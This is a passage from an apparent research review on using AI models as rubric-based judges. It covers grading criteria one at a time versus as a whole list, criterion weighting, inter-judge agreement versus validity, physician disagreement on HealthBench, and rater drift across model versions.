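Liao and colleagues then trained Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, to make its full-list verdicts match its separate ones, which cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. They note that training the separate verdicts to match the full-list ones would be equally valid. Rewriting the rules also helped. The two best revisions used explicit priorities and exceptions, which resolved about a fifth of the exchanges but made 4% newly inconsistent.

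These rules apply to every conversation, whereas an item-specific rubric is shorter and adds up points. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found the same problem with HealthBench's criteria. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 89% of criteria whether it judged them alone or in a list, but all the verdicts stayed the same for only 36% of the answers. If each answer had ten criteria and each verdict had an independent 11% chance of changing, about 30% of answers would have no changes, so the changes seem to be spread thinly over many answers.

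The judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated an identical evaluation, so random variation doesn't explain these changes. Reordering the list could also change a verdict. Even with only three criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, Qwen3-32B's scores on all three matched across the two conditions for just 41% of answers, although a five-point scale also leaves more room for small changes.

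Pan and colleagues compared the methods' accuracy. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that were met and its accuracy on criteria that were not.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole list, with reasoning | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One criterion per call, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One criterion per call, with reasoning | 77.4% | 82.2% |

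The way Pan and colleagues built their test probably exaggerates the advantage of separate calls. They had four models grade whole lists and kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed, so the test consists of criteria that had caused trouble in a list. They then settled the correct verdicts by having models grade those criteria one at a time, so separate calls are scored against answers that came from separate grading. Two people checked 160 of these answers and agreed with 85% of them.

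Pan and colleagues also compared three judges without using those answers. When GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 graded one model's replies against the whole list of criteria at once, without reasoning, their scores ranged from 55% to 80%. When they graded each criterion in a separate call, with reasoning, the range narrowed to 62–74%. The judges became more consistent with one another, but not necessarily more accurate.

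A criterion can also lose its meaning when a judge reads it alone. "Gives the daily limit" makes sense after a criterion about paracetamol, but a judge that sees only those words can't tell which drug they refer to. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) organised experts' criteria under broader headings and made controlled changes to responses. In all six settings, judges detected violations better when they saw a criterion with its headings than when they saw it alone. The safest approach therefore seems to be one criterion per call, with enough context to make it clear. Rao and Callison-Burch note that separate calls add much less to the cost than their number would suggest.

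### Weights and duplicates

Two criteria that reward nearly the same thing give it double weight. Suppose the ibuprofen rubric had a fourth positive criterion, "explains that ibuprofen makes haemorrhage more likely", also worth 5 points. Answer A, which only warns about bleeding, would earn points twice for that warning. Answer B names an alternative with its daily limit and advises asking a pharmacist, but it would miss the points for both bleeding criteria because it doesn't mention bleeding.

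| Rubric | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria (5 + 3 + 2 points) | 5/10 = 0.50 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| With the near-duplicate (5 + 5 + 3 + 2 points) | 10/15 = 0.67 | 5/15 = 0.33 |

The answers haven't changed, but a tie has become a clear win for A. Giving the two bleeding criteria 2.5 points each would restore the tie. Choosing the weights is harder when criteria overlap only partly, because the right reduction depends on how much they overlap.

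Duplicate criteria also magnify the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses the bleeding warning in answer A, it will probably miss it on both criteria, and A will lose 0.67 instead of 0.50. But duplicates can make a rubric look more reliable, because answers that meet one criterion nearly always meet the other, which tends to raise KR-20.

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) lists overlapping criteria among the main faults of rubrics because they penalise one mistake twice. In HealthBench, the answer that failed to call for emergency help was penalised twice in this way. The risk of overlap probably grows with the number of criteria, and RubricHub averages more than 30 per question in medicine and writing.

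A rubric can also call a criterion mandatory but give it too little weight to lower the score much. ResearchRubrics weights criteria from −5 to +5 and calls those at 4 or 5 "mandatory", meaning that an answer that misses one is fundamentally flawed. But it scores answers by adding up the points, so with one criterion worth 5 and 25 worth 2 each, an answer that misses only the mandatory one still scores 50/55, or 0.91. If a requirement is essential, the rubric needs to cap the score of any answer that misses it.

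Negative weights can also add error. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with only positive criteria, and it scored 66.2 on HealthBench. A version trained with penalties as well scored 63.2, a drop they attribute to the judge's poor accuracy in grading negative criteria.

That may have more to do with how the criteria are phrased than with checking for something absent. In Pan and colleagues' test, three of four judges were slightly more accurate on criteria that required an answer to leave content out than on those that required it to include content. On HealthBench, the judge has to say "true" when a fault is present, which is easier to get backwards. But the two studies used different judges and tasks, so phrasing is only a possible explanation.

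### Expert-written and model-written criteria

Experts take a long time to write rubrics. Sharma and colleagues report more than 2,800 hours of human work on ResearchRubrics, which covers only 101 questions. They did not use a language model to draft any of the criteria, because people who review a model's draft may stay too close to it.

They then had a model expand the experts' criteria with extra qualifications and examples. With two levels, the judges' macro F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, close to what random guessing would give if both verdicts were equally common. With three levels, it fell by 0.15 to 0.19.

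The large drop probably occurred because the expanded criteria changed what an answer had to include. A model might expand "states the bleeding risk" into "clearly states the bleeding risk, including stomach bleeding, and lists its warning signs". An answer that meets the first version can fail the second. If the experts graded the reports using the original wording, as seems likely, the judges were applying different criteria from the experts. The experiment is good evidence against letting a model embellish finished criteria, but weaker evidence about rubrics that a model writes from scratch.

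Dhole and Agichtein's comparison is closer to that case, and there a small model's rubrics were a poor substitute for the physicians'.

RubricHub uses much stronger models and a more elaborate method, in three stages:

1. A model sees the question, a sample answer and a set of principles for good rubrics, and writes candidate criteria. The sample answer is meant to keep them specific.
2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, contribute candidates. A model merges them, removes repetition and resolves conflicts.
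3. A model compares two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for what makes an excellent answer exceptional. "Is the code correct?" might lead to a criterion about handling a particular edge case efficiently.

The third stage addresses the tendency of easy rubrics to give all good answers nearly full marks. Even Qwen3-235B, a large model, scored only about 0.6 on average with the finished rubrics.

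To test each stage, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the resulting rubrics. Its HealthBench score was 60.9 when GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics directly, 63.8 with the sample answers and principles, 65.0 with several models, and 66.2 with all three stages. They also wrote new rubrics for the medical questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Training on these gave a HealthBench score of 62.1, compared with 47.7 for Gunjal and colleagues' original rubrics. Different models wrote the two sets, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

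Since physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, these results suggest that model-written rubrics can reward much of what physicians want. But HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so a model that has learned to cover many likely criteria could score higher without giving better advice. Li and colleagues did not train a model on expert-written rubrics for the same questions, so the results don't show which kind of rubric is better for training.

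The study also compared judges with people on 940 criteria. Agreement (kappa) was 0.58 for a small judge and 0.74–0.80 for judges with 30 billion parameters or more. This comparison tests how judges apply the criteria, but not whether the criteria cover the right things.

*From Structure to Validity* compared criteria that models wrote as a flat list with criteria they wrote as a tree of broad headings and specific points. The trees covered more of the experts' criteria and included more valid new ones, even when the flat method got the same number of attempts. The structure therefore seems to help models add criteria they would otherwise leave out.

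Experts also introduce errors, especially by leaving out what seems obvious to them. In the Arabic benchmark, judges diverged systematically from human experts on criteria that relied on unstated cultural knowledge. Its paper recommends putting all the necessary knowledge in the criterion, so that a judge doesn't have to share the writer's background. A model could help an expert find these gaps, as long as the expert checks that its additions don't change the requirement.

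It may be hard for anyone to write criteria for prose quality that override a judge's own taste. The LessWrong post *on slop 1* gave a model careful grading instructions and compared its choices with the author's own blind rankings. The author preferred the human-written text to a model's rewrite in 90% of cases, while the judge did so in only 5%. This is one person's taste and one set of instructions, but the gap is too wide to explain by a few unclear words.

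## When judges agree, are their scores right?

Clarifying a criterion until judges agree can make all of them wrong, where before only some were. Suppose an answer to the ibuprofen question ends with "see a doctor if the headache gets worse". Some judges mark "advises asking a pharmacist or doctor" as met. Others don't, because the answer doesn't mention asking about the painkiller. If someone adds "any mention of a doctor counts" to the criterion, all the judges will mark it as met. But if the physician who wrote the criterion meant advice about the painkiller, the clearer wording has made the scores more reliable but less valid.

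### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

In October 2026, Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim tested this kind of clarification in *Agreement Without Alignment*. Their five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The judges scored three sets of texts that people had already rated: news summaries (SummEval), replies to health questions (HealthBench) and chatbot replies (USR Topical-Chat).

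For a fifth of the texts, each judge gave a verdict and a short reason for every criterion. Han and Kim ranked the criteria by how often pairs of judges disagreed. Opus then read the cases that had split the judges, along with the judges' reasons, and rewrote the 23 most disputed criteria. Human ratings played no part in choosing or rewriting them. As a control, Opus rewrote 23 of the other criteria under the same instructions.

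The judges scored the remaining texts with the original rubrics, the clarified rubrics, the control versions and three other variants, for a total of 129,770 requests. The table shows the effect of clarifying the disputed criteria.

| Dataset | Agreement between judges, against the original | Agreement between judges, against the control | Agreement with people, against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
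| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

Han and Kim measured agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha. They decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Only the two SummEval changes qualified. The control shows that rewriting the criteria in just any way would not have had the same effect.

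On SummEval, the judges' scores came no closer to the experts' scores, although the confidence interval (−0.037 to 0.021) does not rule out a small improvement. The HealthBench test was weaker because Opus rewrote only five of the 34 criteria, and those five covered 15% of the verdicts. Agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

On all three datasets, judges agreed with people slightly more when Opus had rewritten the undisputed criteria than the disputed ones. The differences were 0.007 to 0.022, and none was clearly distinguishable from zero. The undisputed criteria also came with examples more often (16 of 23, against 12 of 23), which may have increased agreement.

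Han and Kim suggest that the editor may have chosen a reading that the human raters didn't use. The judges' reasons show that a criterion has two readings, but not which one the raters used. Opus, the editor, was also one of the judges, so it might have favoured readings that Claude models share. On SummEval, that probably doesn't fully explain the rise in agreement, because agreement rose more among the three small judges, which came from different companies, than among the three Claude models. On the other two datasets, agreement rose more among the Claude models.

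### Judges that make the same mistakes

Searching for criteria that judges disagree on will miss any that all the judges get wrong. While preparing their experiment, Han and Kim tried a HealthBench criterion under which a reply fails if it asks the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that consisted entirely of questions. Haiku correctly wrote that the reply failed, but gave the verdict "met".

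Judges would rarely be wrong on the same case if they made their mistakes independently. Three judges that are each right 90% of the time would all be wrong on only 0.1% of cases, and their majority vote would be wrong on 2.8%. If they always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every case and still be wrong on 10% of them.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured where real judges fall between these extremes. The judges chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared their choices with trusted labels. They then calculated how many independent judges a panel was worth:

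**effective number = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)**

Ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Some of their shared errors may be errors in the labels, because accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label.

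Shared errors also make differences between AI systems look more certain than they are. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system was significantly better when the analysis treated every vote as independent evidence, but not when it accounted for judges voting on the same examples.

A more varied panel isn't always more accurate. Adding five small models to six stronger ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

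In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Rao and Callison-Burch found the same problem with rubric criteria, even between different kinds of model. They compared three language models with Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. On seven sets of texts rated on scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with people.

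For each of those sets, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 mistakes Jev was most confident about. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86% and 48%. Passing Jev's or the Decider's uncertain verdicts to one of these language models therefore added little accuracy, at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

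Some of these mistakes are debatable. Where several people had rated each text, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Shared training may also explain some of the overlap, because the Decider's training code uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a close relative of one of the language models in the comparison.

### Agreement on the wrong qualities

Judges can also agree because they value the same things, which may not be what people value. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 judges. In its clearest test, three people and five judges each rated 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

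| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer did the task | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Whether it contained made-up content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

When scoring language and made-up content, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed much less with people. A developer who saw only the first two columns would think the judges were as good as human raters. The gap was smaller for whether the answer did the task, which raters could check against explicit requirements.

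Averaging more AI judges removes their individual quirks but not a preference they share. On language, one judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two people's scores, and five judges together reached 0.38. Mukherjee and colleagues project that adding more similar judges would raise this to no more than about 0.40. One additional person reached 0.43, and a very large panel of people would reach about 0.73 if their individual differences average out in the usual way. The judges' shared preference therefore matters much more than the small gap between 0.40 and 0.43 suggests.

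The gap between how much the judges agreed with one another and how much they agreed with people varied, and it almost disappeared in Telugu. One of the five judges was GPT-4, an old model. The study classed only one rubric as objective, so it can't establish that checkable criteria always work better.

Song and colleagues argue that judges often respond to the same superficial cues, such as formatting, fluency and a confident tone. In one example, a model wrote an investor pitch for a company selling after-school tutoring in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 9.3, praising its presentation. Neither mentioned that China had banned this kind of for-profit tutoring in 2021.

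When the judges had to recall relevant knowledge and write their own rubrics first, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9. The judges now disagreed more, although two had noticed serious problems. A shared criterion about the ban would have directed all three judges to it, if the rubric's writer knew about the ban.

This example shows that lower agreement can accompany better judgement, but without human ratings, the study can't show how often this happens. Across 32 models, the judges also agreed less about individual pieces of writing when better models wrote them. Song and colleagues attribute this to superficial cues failing on good writing. Agreement could also be lower because of restriction of range, if better models write pieces of more similar quality.

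The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but they agreed less on the scores of individual pieces (0.72). This disagreement matters more in training, where each answer's score affects what the model learns, than when comparing averages.

### How often do physicians disagree?

Researchers usually check AI judges against human verdicts, but people also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. Each of the 29,511 cases paired one reply with one criterion and was usually graded by two physicians, who disagreed 22.5% of the time. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore only about 0.37.

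Some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% includes both real differences between replies and disagreements about the same reply.

The criterion explained even less of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, between 3.6% and 6.9%. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone won't solve the problem. However, if all the criteria were about equally vague, physicians would disagree about equally often on each, even if clearer wording could help with every one. The data also cover only 34 criteria, which HealthBench reuses across many conversations. Physicians may agree more or less often on criteria written for a single conversation.

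Missing information had a clearer effect. Other physicians had already labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians can agree that a good reply should make clear when the evidence is uncertain, but they find it harder to agree on a reply when the user has left something out. If someone asks about ibuprofen without listing their other medicines, one physician may accept a general warning about blood thinners, while another expects a follow-up question about what the person takes.

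Even so, these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and medical specialty didn't help explain it. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, but no physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't measure that.

When two physicians give opposite verdicts, a judge can match only one of them. The physicians agreed 77.5% of the time, so a judge that matched them whenever they agreed would match a randomly chosen physician about 89% of the time (77.5% plus half of the remaining 22.5%). A judge can therefore agree with physicians more often than they agree with one another. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's own judge, agrees with physicians about as closely as they agree with one another, though the physicians' agreement varies by topic (a macro F1 of 0.57 to 0.73).

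If five judges give the same verdict on a case that divides physicians, their agreement doesn't show which physicians are right. The judges may all share one of the two defensible readings.

### Dropping disputed criteria instead

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, used disagreement between judges differently, and their scores did come closer to human ones. Instead of rewriting disputed criteria, they removed them. For each criterion they calculated:

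**measurability = (answers on which all judges agree + 1) ÷ (all answers + 2)**

The strictest setting kept only criteria that scored at least 0.80. With ten answers, a criterion would survive if the judges were unanimous on nine (10/12, or 0.83), but not on eight (9/12, or 0.75). In a test on JudgmentBench, a set of 30 legal tasks, each with its own expert-written rubric, agreement between the judges' majority verdict and human labels rose from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743.

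Chen and colleagues say the method used no human labels to choose criteria. But they also say the panel that evaluated the JudgmentBench answers was part human and part AI. If the same panel supplied the measurability scores, human verdicts did influence which criteria were chosen.

Dropping criteria can raise agreement without improving any verdicts. Suppose judges match people 90% of the time on six clear criteria and 60% of the time on four vague ones. Their overall agreement is 78%. If the developer deletes the vague criteria, it rises to 90%, even though the judges' verdicts on the other six are the same as before. Rewriting the vague criteria keeps all ten in the test, but it can make the verdicts worse if the editor chooses the wrong reading.

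The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues measured agreement on the criteria that survived, while Han and Kim measured agreement on scores for the same qualities before and after rewriting. The tasks also differed, since legal rubrics mostly list specific points to look for and SummEval asks for ratings of qualities such as coherence.

Dropping criteria reduces what a rubric covers. Chen and colleagues don't report how many criteria they kept on JudgmentBench, but on two sets of financial tasks they kept only 286 of 624 and 81 of 195. A disputed criterion may also be important. For example, if judges can't agree on whether an answer's warning about ibuprofen is clear enough, deleting that criterion would remove the rubric's main safety check.

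Measurability also poorly predicted which individual criteria matched human labels on the legal tasks, with a correlation of 0.127. The AI judges marked criteria as met 56–63% of the time, compared with 47% for people, and filtering by agreement can't correct leniency that all the judges share.

Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. This would keep the disputed criteria without leaving their meaning to a model.

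Even human rubric scores may not measure quality well. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored some with rubrics and compared others in pairs. The document intended to be better won 66.9% of the direct comparisons but received the higher rubric score only 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half), barely better than chance.

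The better documents were usually longer, which complicates this result. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better documents was associated with length. They can't tell how much of that was bias and how much was the extra detail that good legal work often needs. The rubrics may also have covered different qualities from the ones Claude had varied. In either case, a judge that reproduced the lawyers' rubric scores perfectly would still have struggled to identify the documents Claude had written to be better.

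## Do judges drift over time, and do rubrics stop it?

*Rater drift* is a change over time in how severely a judge scores or what standard the judge applies. It can make comparisons between scores from different dates unreliable, such as last year's model's scores against this year's.

A judge may change in severity, becoming stricter or more generous overall. It may also use the scale differently, for example by no longer giving 1s and 5s, even if its average stays the same. Or it may start to interpret a criterion differently. In the ibuprofen example, a judge that used to accept any mention of a doctor as meeting the criterion "advises asking a pharmacist or doctor" might start to require advice about the painkiller.

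When a rubric uses yes-or-no criteria, the total score falls if the judge becomes harsher overall or if it starts reading one criterion more strictly. A developer has to check the scores on each criterion to tell which happened, because general harshness lowers most of them and a stricter reading lowers only one.

### How much do human examiners drift?

*Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report from the University of Bristol, analysed the marking of a national writing test in England. As a check, markers periodically scored pupils' work for which an expert panel had already agreed the correct marks. On the shorter writing task, new markers began 0.9 of a mark too severe on average, and experienced markers 0.4. By the fifth check, the new markers had become half a mark more lenient and the experienced ones a quarter of a mark, so the drift made them more accurate. According to the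 report, however, the markers knew about the checks and could lose their jobs over them, so they may have taken more care than usual.

Drift can also lower scores. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, examiners in a clinical examination scored the same filmed performances 1.3 points (6.2%) lower when they saw them late in the sequence than when they saw them early.

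Larger studies mostly find that individual raters vary while the group stays stable. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 American raters gave to answers experts had already scored. The group became neither more nor less accurate over time, but individuals varied considerably from day to day. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) also found that individual raters changed over time, whether novices, experienced raters or team leaders. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) studied an English literature examination and found that most raters were stable, though some changed in accuracy and more changed how they used the scale.

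Over longer periods, a rater's past severity is a poor guide to their current severity. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) found no drift within a marking period in two school examinations in England, but markers' severity from one year to the next was only moderately correlated in geography and not significantly correlated in psychology. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Harik, Clauser and colleagues, 2009) found that, in an American medical licensing examination, a correction for severity estimated at one time became much less useful over several months and sometimes made the scores worse.

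These individual changes may have little effect on an examination as a whole. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) reports that three years of drift changed students' scores by less than one point, on tests with score ranges 432 to 582 points wide. With hundreds of raters, one who becomes stricter can offset another who becomes more lenient. When a developer uses a single AI judge, any change in that judge affects every answer, with no other judges to offset it.

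### How examination boards detect drift

In on-screen marking, exam boards mix answers with agreed marks into each examiner's work. Tisi, Whitehouse and colleagues (2013) report in *A review of literature on marking reliability research* that if an examiner in England gets too many of these wrong, the board suspends them until a senior colleague has given feedback. If the problem continues on one question, the examiner stops marking it and others re-mark the answers that examiner has already marked.

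Re-marking is necessary because applying the same correction to every answer can't undo drift. If an examiner was two marks too severe in the first week and accurate in the second, adding one mark to every answer leaves the first week's marks one too low and the second week's one too high.

Researchers also estimate severity with a many-facet Rasch model, which separates it from the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions. For two neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4:

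**log-odds of the higher score = candidate's ability − question's difficulty − rater's severity − difficulty of that step**

In symbols, leaving out a scaling constant:

**ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θⱼ − βᵢ − βᵣ − dₖ**

Here Pₖ is the probability of score k, θⱼ is candidate j's ability, βᵢ is question i's difficulty, βᵣ is rater r's severity, and dₖ is the difficulty of moving from score k − 1 to k. Suppose the candidate's ability is 1, the question's difficulty is 0, and the difficulty of moving from a 3 to a 4 is 0.5. If a rater with a severity of 0 is choosing between those two scores, the log-odds of a 4 are 0.5, which is a probability of 62%. If the rater's severity rises to 1, the probability falls to 38%.

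To measure drift, researchers replace each rater's single severity βᵣ with βᵣₜ, a separate severity for each period t. In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, Uto (2022) assumes that a rater's severity is usually close to what it was in the previous period, which makes the estimates more accurate. Uto also gives each rater their own step difficulties, which show whether the rater avoids the extremes of the scale.

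If all the raters became stricter together, the model could not distinguish this from the candidates becoming weaker unless some answers had agreed marks. The model also assumes that a rater is about equally strict with every candidate and question. It fitted Baird and colleagues' data poorly, probably because that assumption was wrong.

### What can change in an AI judge?

Fatigue doesn't affect the scores of a fixed model with a fixed prompt. Tisi and colleagues report that human markers tend to score good work more generously after weak work, but an AI judge that grades each answer in a separate call doesn't have the previous answer in its input. Its scores can still change because its output is sampled at random, because someone edits the prompt, or because the provider replaces the model.

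Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested all three, and fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times. They used the exam's rubric, which has five competencies worth 200 points each and is the same for every essay. Most of the judges also scored 1,400 American school essays.

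Random sampling had little effect on how strictly the judges scored. Turning most of the randomness off changed each judge's average score by at most 9 points out of 1,000. Repeated scores from the same judge were very consistent, but averaging them didn't correct for a judge that was too strict.

Changes to the prompt mattered more. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the judges' order from strictest to most lenient stayed nearly the same in Portuguese, but not in English. Asking for one overall score instead of five made some judges stricter and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

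### What happens when the version changes?

The judges differed greatly in severity. Their average scores for the Brazilian essays ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it, yet their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. On the American essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges was 15–33% of the score range, compared with about 1% between two trained human raters.

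The next table shows how scores for the Brazilian essays changed from one version of a judge to another.

| Version change | Average score | Correlation with people | Weighted kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
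| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five changes in average score were statistically significant. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would have lowered a school's scores by 0.74 of a standard deviation, even if the students wrote equally well.

The correlation with people never fell, so a developer monitoring only that would have noticed nothing wrong. Sunkavalli had predicted that kappa wouldn't reflect the changes either, but it moved in four of the five cases. Kappa still doesn't show whether a judge has become stricter or more lenient.

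The direction of the change was unpredictable, even within the Sonnet family. Nova Lite scored essays 148 points below the human average, and Nova 2 Lite improved on this, scoring them only 23 points below. Sonnet's scores fell from 56 points below the human average to 189 below.

These results come from one hosting platform, so changes in the software that runs the models may have contributed. The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from websites where students submit practice work, and are a rough standard. This affects how closely each judge appears to match human scorers, but not the differences between versions, because both versions scored the same essays.

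Severity also depended on the quality of the essay. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is statistical, because an essay with a very high human score is more likely to have been overrated. The American essays each had two human scores, so Sunkavalli could reduce this effect by grouping essays by one score and comparing the judges with the other. On two of the four American sets, the judges were still harsher on stronger essays. They were not on the third, and on the fourth they were harsher on weaker essays.

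### One impression colouring every criterion

*Halo* is the tendency to let an overall impression affect the score on every criterion. An examiner who likes a fluent answer about ibuprofen may give it credit for stating a daily limit when it doesn't. To detect this, Sunkavalli used a Rasch model to remove the effect of each essay's general quality, then measured whether a judge's remaining errors on different criteria were correlated.

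The planned comparison suggested that AI judges had at least as much halo as trained people, but the AI judges had scored Brazilian essays and the people American ones. When both scored the same American essays, the AI judges' typical correlation was lower. It was 0.19 on one set, compared with 0.36–0.47 for the people, and 0.37 on another, compared with 0.53–0.59. Because the result depended heavily on the method, Sunkavalli treats the question as open.

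Halo can also change between versions of a judge. On the Brazilian essays it rose from 0.25 to 0.49 between the two Nova models and fell from 0.38 to 0.16 between the two Llama models. A developer who uses scores on separate criteria to find a model's weaknesses could therefore see a different pattern after updating the judge.

Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced the halo effect in five of six judges and cut the typical correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. This is another reason to grade one criterion at a time.

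### When people change the criteria

Even if the judge stays the same, the people who write the rubric may change their minds. Shreya Shankar and colleagues described this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of nine practitioners using a tool for building AI evaluations. The practitioners needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but reading the outputs changed what they thought the criteria should be. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift* and concluded that people can't settle some criteria before seeing a model's outputs.

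Later work deliberately uses this. RubricHub, for example, adds criteria after comparing two strong answers. But Han and Kim's experiment gives reason not to leave such revisions to a model alone.

Revising a rubric also makes old and new scores incomparable. Suppose the author of the ibuprofen rubric reads an answer that recommends aspirin and adds a criterion worth −4 for it. The original answer, which suggested paracetamol, avoids this fault too. Under the formula that awards points for avoiding faults, its score rises from 11/14 (0.79) to 15/18 (0.83), though not a word of it has changed. The developer has to re-score every earlier answer with the new rubric. (A rubric used in training may need further revision as the model's answers change.)

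### What can a rubric hold in place?

An item-specific rubric with yes-or-no criteria has no scale, so judges can't drift in how they use one, but it only partly limits changes in how severely they grade. Differences between judges explained 0.2% of the variance in scores in Lin's study, where judges had official marking standards, and 16.7% in Sunkavalli's study, which used a generic rubric for essays. The comparison favours specific guidance, but Lin's six judges were only two models at different levels of reasoning effort, and most of the questions had known answers.

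Lin's other experiment is better evidence that a reference answer limits how much judges' severity changes, because the judges became much more generous only when they had neither the reference answer nor the criteria. Specific criteria without a reference answer seem to let judges differ more, as Flathers and colleagues' three judges did on HealthBench-Psych.

A rubric also limits changes in interpretation only to the extent that its wording is precise. A new version of a judge is unlikely to interpret "reaches 4x + 5" differently, but it might well apply a different standard for a "clear" warning. None of these studies compared two versions of a judge on the same item-specific rubrics, so we don't know how much such rubrics reduce the effect of an update.

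### Re-scoring a fixed set of answers

The examination boards' method works for AI judges too. A developer keeps a set of *anchor answers* that people have scored, and has the judge re-score them whenever the model, the prompt or the rubric changes:

1. Choose answers that cover the full range of quality, including some borderline cases, and collect human verdicts on them.
2. Score them with the current judge, and save the results with the exact model version, prompt and rubric.
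3. After a change, score the same answers again and calculate the difference for each one.
4. Compare the average difference with its margin of error, then look at the criteria separately.
5. Check the new scores against the human verdicts, since the new judge may be better.

The saved results matter because the old judge may no longer be available. During Sunkavalli's study, the platform withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 before the model could score the American essays.

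The smaller the score change a developer wants to detect, the more anchor essays they need. Sunkavalli would have detected each of the four larger version changes at least 86% of the time with 20 essays, but would have needed about 100 to detect the 19-point change in Opus. If the differences between two versions' scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, the margin of error for the average difference is about 23 points with 20 essays and 10 with 100.

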